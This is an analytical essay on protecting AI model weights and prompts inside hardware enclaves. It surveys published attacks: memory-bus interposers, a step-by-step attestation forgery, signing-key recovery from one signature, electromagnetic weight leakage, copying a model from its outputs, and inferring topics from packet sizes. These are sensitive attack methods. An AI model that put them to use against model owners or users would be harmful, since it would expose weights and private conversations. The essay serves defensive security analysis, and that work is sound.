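Enforcing constant-time code does not rule out every side-channel attack on an enclave, although *Assume but Verify* states that it "ensures side-channels cannot be exploited". Another 114 lines of the program are unverified, and constant-time source code does not prevent ciphertext leaks or stop a compiler from adding branches. Cryptographers have addressed the compiler problem by proving that particular compiler steps preserve the constant-time property, or by carrying the proof through to the machine code, but they have done this for cryptographic routines rather than machine learning frameworks.

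A linear model is also an easy case because it only multiplies and adds. The natural next targets would be an exponential function, a softmax and a matrix multiplication. These are small, many models use them, and they change less often than the code around them.

AI systems that write proofs could reduce the work involved. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, so the owner would not have to trust the AI system. A person would still have to read the statement being proved, since a correct proof is of little use if the statement leaves out a secret or assumes too weak a host. Nothing automatically catches a leak that an AI-written audit misses, so these audits would be most useful for suggesting code paths and input values, which the developer could then test by recording traces.

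### Can anyone validate a framework that changes every week?

The most practical objections to validation are that machine learning frameworks are large and constantly changing. A framework such as PyTorch supports many processors and kinds of model, and no company could trace every combination each week. But a company that runs one model needs to validate only the code that model uses, on the processors it has chosen. It can also leave out code it doesn't need, as *Privado* did by generating a program for each model. Spielman and colleagues make a similar point about TensorFlow Microlite, which leaves less code for the owner to trust than the full framework.

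Tracing is slow but feasible. If SNPeek's slowdown were the same for a language model, a request that normally takes one second would take about 20 minutes with page tracking and over five hours with single-stepping. A company could run 100 such requests with page tracking in about a day and a half on one machine, or faster on several. It could single-step only the activation functions and other small routines.

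The company would still have to decide how to handle urgent updates. Waiting for a full test leaves known security flaws open, but installing the update at once means running unvalidated code. A sensible compromise is to test the changed functions, install the update and then complete the full test. The company should say in its published results which builds have passed only the test of the changed functions.

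Speed is a more fundamental problem because some optimizations work by processing some inputs differently from others. The servers that Jo and colleagues attacked do this, as do mixture-of-experts models, and a test would correctly report both as leaking. Running all of DeepSeek-V2 Lite's experts for every token would remove the leak, but would take more than ten times as much computation in that part of the model. The owner can't just declare the choice of experts public, because that choice can reveal most of the text.

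Random dummy work, as in SNPeek's repair, would add less overhead but protect less well when the same secret affects many steps. In the worst case, the values of ε add up across those steps. If each token of a reply reveals information about the prompt with ε = 0.1, the total after 100 tokens is 10, and the formula no longer gives a useful limit. For confidential prompts, an owner may have to turn the optimization off or run the model where the host can't observe the choices.

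Zhang and colleagues object more broadly to the cryptographic approach because they consider constant-time code impractical for general-purpose programs. They would rather measure each program's leaks and find a repair that suits it. Spielman and colleagues argue that machine learning code should be "robust by design" on any platform, however developers use it.

Each position is reasonable for different parts of the same service. Like cryptographic code, the arithmetic in a neural network consists of a few short routines that millions of people use, and removing their branches often adds little overhead. Maintainers can repair these routines once for everyone. The server, the tokenizer and any program that counts or filters users' data vary much more between companies, so it makes more sense to measure each deployment of them.

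Finally, a program passes only for the chosen leakage model, as with the constant-time scan in SNPeek's tests. A useful result therefore has to specify the build, processor, firmware version, secrets and observations it covers. For example, a company might report that neither the weights nor the prompts affected which pages and cache lines a specific build used on a specific Xeon processor, and that it did not test instruction counts or timing. An owner worried about prompts could reasonably rely on this report, but someone with valuable weights would also need the instruction-count and timing tests.

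## What could still be lost if the code leaked nothing?

Even if the code leaked nothing, an attacker could still tap the server's memory with a cheap device, copy the model by asking it questions, or guess the subject of a conversation from the sizes of encrypted packets. A bug in the enclave's own program could expose both the weights and the prompts. Side-channel validation does little to prevent any of these. It mainly helps against attackers who control a server's software but can't touch its hardware.

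### Devices on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, where it can record or change the signals passing through. In September and October 2025, two groups of university researchers published three attacks that used interposers. A fourth followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory type | What it broke | What the device does | Cost |
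|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects memory addresses | Under €50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | SGX | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Records ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Makes writes disappear | "Low-cost" |

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks to deterministic encryption, the weakness that enables the ciphertext side channel on AMD machines. Software can't read the ciphertext on Intel machines, but a device on the bus can.

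The Battering RAM device passes the startup checks because it behaves normally while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch, and the device redirects requests for protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible sources of attack.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used tweezers and a soldering iron to build their device from second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000. The device could observe only one memory channel, and TDX needs a server with at least 16, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the caches to force the data out to memory, and used a controlled channel to stop the enclave at the right moments. Schneier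 (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker therefore needs to control the operating system as well as the hardware.

Their target was the Intel enclave that holds the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, on which all its SGX and TDX attestations depend. To sign something, this enclave picks a fresh secret number, k, and uses pieces of it to choose entries from a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts of the table's entries and matched them with the entries the enclave used, which gave them k. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d:

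s = (z + r × d) / k, so d = (s × k − z) / r

Here z is a fingerprint of the signed message, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 23, with r = 5, s = 21, z = 3 and k = 4. Then s × k − z is 81, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 23. Dividing 12 by 5 means finding the number that gives a remainder of 12 when multiplied by 5. That number is 7, because 5 × 7 = 35 also leaves 12, so the private key is 7. One signature was enough to recover Intel's real key.

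AMD's ciphertext hiding doesn't stop the attack, because it blocks only the hypervisor's reads. On a Zen 5 server with this feature, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time routine.

### How a stolen key makes a fake enclave pass as real

An attacker who wants a company's weights can tap any genuine Intel server with current firmware, including one the attacker has bought. It doesn't need to be the machine that runs the model.

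1. The attacker extracts the Provisioning Certification Key from that server.
2. The attacker creates an attestation key and signs it with the stolen key. Normally, only Intel's own software can obtain this signature.
3. The attacker writes a report that contains the measurement the model's owner expects and the public key of an ordinary, unprotected program.
4. The owner checks the signature and the measurement, finds both correct, and sends the key to the weights.

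The attacker then has the whole model, whatever its size. If a user's connection ends at the fake enclave, the attacker can also read the prompts.

Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, without stealing any key from Nvidia. They used it with a forged TDX report to attack two applications, one of them a front end for language models. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection. An owner who checks the CPU and GPU reports separately may not notice that they come from different machines.

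WireTap had already shown the same weakness in SGX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes. They used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets.

A flaw in the protocol that carries the attestation can also let a connection reach the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of linking the two, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing for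 WhatsApp.

### Proving who owns the machine

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also announces no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Older SGX processors for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they protected at most 512 MB of memory. The server version protects up to 1 TB, and a large model needs that space.

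Intel instead tells customers to find out how well a machine is physically protected. Ordinary attestation doesn't help, because it identifies the chip but not who has it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard, describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about five milliseconds to an attestation check on Intel machines.

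If a cloud provider signs a list of its chips' identification numbers, an attacker can't pass off a report forged with a key stolen from their own server. The report's signature is valid, but the key comes with Intel's certificate for that server's chip, whose number is not on the list.

The method assumes that nobody can tamper with the machines on the list. If a technician extracts a key inside the data centre, forged reports will carry a listed number and pass until someone revokes it. Intel's tool issues statements that are valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in channel for revoking them, so owners should ask for much shorter validity periods.

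### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that, without reading anything, corrupts a write command on its way to the memory module. The module discards the command, leaving the old data in place, and the device blocks the module's error signal. If an enclave replaces a 1 with a 0 and the write disappears, the next read returns 1, correctly decrypted.

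The researchers used dropped writes to put a TDX virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. Intel recommends its optional integrity protection against Battering RAM, but this protection would probably not detect a dropped write, because the old data still match their old integrity code. The device takes minutes to install and runs at full memory speed, whereas earlier DDR5 devices slowed the memory. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

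Other attacks reach a similar result without any device. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret at the root of attestation from AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. The chip stores this 256-bit secret in fuses that software can't read. Shen and Qin found that software could burn them, which turns a 0 into a 1 and leaves a 1 unchanged. They burn one fuse, restart the server and check whether the key derived from the secret has changed. If it has, the bit was 0. At five minutes per restart, all 256 bits would take about 21 hours.

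The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which administrators can often do remotely. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. A model's owner is still at risk, because the stolen secret lets an attacker forge reports for any firmware version, including the newest. An owner can avoid the problem by rejecting Milan machines.

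XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP that uses only software. It reroutes the Secure Processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls, so the processor fails to set up the table of page owners and doesn't detect the failure. A malicious hypervisor can then read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. These flaws are in AMD's products, not the model's code, so validating the code would not reveal them.

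### Listening to the chip

A chip gives off electromagnetic signals that vary slightly with the numbers it processes, even when the instructions are the same. Encrypting the memory or the bus doesn't change this, because the chip computes on unencrypted numbers.

The attacker finds a weight by predicting the signal for every possible value and choosing the value whose prediction best fits the measurements. Suppose the signal is stronger when a result has more 1s in binary, and the attacker sends the inputs 1, 2 and 3 to be multiplied by a hidden weight that is either 3 or 5. A weight of 3 gives 3, 6 and 9, which each have two 1s. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10 and 15, which have two, two and four. If the third signal is stronger than the others, the weight is 5.

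Horvath and colleagues held a probe over the GPU of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of an image network. They needed about 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, compared with millions for an earlier attack on a similar device. They chose the inputs, setting most of them to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

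Horvath and colleagues' experiment on a language model was much more limited. They placed an antenna 100 cm from a consumer GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, with glass in between, and assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. After two million recordings, they ranked the 5,106 possible values. The correct value came first in one of three tests, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They write that exploiting this leak is "not yet practical".

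Text is again easier to recover than weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and placed a probe beneath the processor. They recorded signals during the network's last step, which turns a list of 2,048 numbers into a score for every token. From these signals they identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had produced.

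The researchers then tried to reconstruct the 2,048 numbers, which would let an attacker identify words that were not in the training recordings. For such words, the correct token was among the 100 best guesses, from a vocabulary of 128,256, in 67% of cases. An attacker could use a language model to pick the likeliest candidate from this shortlist. The test conditions were favourable to the attacker, since the researchers fixed the processor's speed and the model always produced the word in the same position.

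Neither study attacked an enclave or a data-centre GPU. The results matter most for models on customers' devices, where an attacker can practise on an identical machine. A developer can disguise a weight w by splitting it with a new random number r for each calculation:

w × x = (w − r) × x + r × x

Neither part reveals w on its own, but the program has to do twice as many multiplications. Metal shielding would block the signal at a distance without slowing the model.

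### Copying the model from its answers

An enclave has to release the model's answers, and the answers contain information about the weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). One of their targets, logistic regression, passes a single weighted sum through a sigmoid to produce a probability p. Anyone who receives p can undo the sigmoid:

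ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A logistic regression model with one input satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x + b, where p is the probability it returns. If it returns 0.731 for x = 0, the left side is 1, so b = 1. If it returns 0.953 for x = 1, the left side is 3, so w₁ = 2. These two queries reveal the whole model. Extracting a neural network took far more queries, about 100 per parameter, with a method that is now dated.

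Large language models expose part of themselves in the same way. Their last step multiplies a hidden list of numbers h by a table W to give the scores z:

z = W × h

For Llama 3.2 1B, z has 128,256 numbers but h has only 2,048, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns. An attacker who collects enough lists can count the independent patterns to learn the length of h, and the patterns themselves give W up to a change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models this way for less than $20. The method doesn't reach the earlier layers, and it needs scores, so a service that returns only text is much harder to attack.

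A competitor may not need the weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts and trains another model to give the same replies. The copy has different weights but acquires some of the original's abilities.

An enclave can't prevent this because the attacker is an ordinary customer, who receives the answers over the encrypted connection as intended. As Horvath and colleagues note, a service can limit the number of queries or make its answers less precise. Query limits can be harder to enforce when a service protects privacy by hiding who sent each request, as WhatsApp's does, because the company can't easily see that thousands of prompts came from the same person.

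### What packet sizes reveal

Most chat services send a reply in pieces as the model produces it, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets vary with the text even without speculative decoding. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers on packet size and timing to recognize conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, across 28 language models. The attacker only has to see the network traffic, as an internet provider or a government can.

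Such an attacker looks for rare conversations, so even a low false-alarm rate matters. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for each real case. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that, for many of the models, an attacker could avoid false alarms entirely at this ratio and still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

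This leak would exist even if the enclave's host were honest. Padding, grouping tokens and adding dummy packets all reduce it, though none removed it completely in the tests. Validation could help if the developer includes packet sizes and times in the leakage model.

### Bugs and logs

If a bug in the enclave's program lets a user read memory beyond the end of a buffer, the program sends out that memory in readable form, and attestation does not detect the bug.

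The host may also get its own code into the enclave. Shen and Qin describe an attack by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables that tell a virtual machine which hardware it has. The host supplies these tables, which can contain small programs, and the attestation at startup doesn't cover them. A malicious host can therefore run its own code in the virtual machine's operating system.

Logs can expose confidential data without an attacker inside the enclave. A developer looking for a fault might record failed prompts in full and send them to an ordinary monitoring service, where many employees can read them. Crash reports are riskier still, since they may include a copy of the memory. A large model's weights would be hard to miss in a log, because 405 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 810 GB. The adapter table from the earlier example would be easier to miss, since its 65,536 weights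 take up only 128 KiB, less than many photographs.

### Would attackers simply choose an easier route?

Checking code for side channels can take months, and on its own it achieves little against an attacker who can learn more, with less effort, from a €50 device or a careless log entry. But not every attacker can use these easier methods.

| Route | Remote intruder with root access | Dishonest cloud operator | State with physical access |
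|---|---|---|---|
| Page faults, caches and instruction counts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also controls the host |
| Device on the server's memory bus | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forged attestation | Yes, unless the owner checks who runs the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Electromagnetic measurement | No | Possible, but untested on data-centre GPUs | Possible, but untested on data-centre GPUs |
| Copying from answers | Yes, as a customer | Yes, as a customer | Yes, as a customer |
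| Packet sizes and timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bugs and logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case for validation is strongest against a remote intruder. Someone who breaks into the host from another country controls its page tables and interrupts but can't plug anything into the motherboard. The intruder can still buy a server, steal its attestation key and divert connections to it, so the owner first has to check who runs the machine and reject processors with known flaws. Once those checks are in place, side channels are one of the few ways left to reach the weights or prompts inside a correctly written enclave. They are also hard to notice. Hornetz and colleagues recovered each prompt in a fraction of a second, whereas restarting a server 256 times would attract attention.

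How much validation helps against a dishonest operator depends on how many people are involved. A single administrator who works remotely has about the same options as the intruder, and validation helps just as much. If the whole company is dishonest, it can install interposers and sign ownership statements for the tampered machines. Validation then only forces it to use a method that requires more people and leaves hardware as evidence. That may deter a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but an owner shouldn't count on it.

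A model on a customer's premises is harder to protect. A bank that runs a software company's model on its own servers has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and no trustworthy third party can vouch for it. Checking the code for leaks of the weights would not be worthwhile there unless the model's owner can also secure the machine. The owner may do better to keep the most valuable models off such servers and rely on a contract to protect the rest.

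A state with physical access can tap the bus, order the operator to cooperate, or tamper with servers before delivery. Testing the model's code won't prevent these attacks, so the owner's choice is where to put the machines and whom to let near them. But intelligence services also break into computers remotely, in countries where they can't enter the data centre. A state attacking this way has the funding and patience to repeat a measurement thousands of times, and leak-free code takes away one of its best options.
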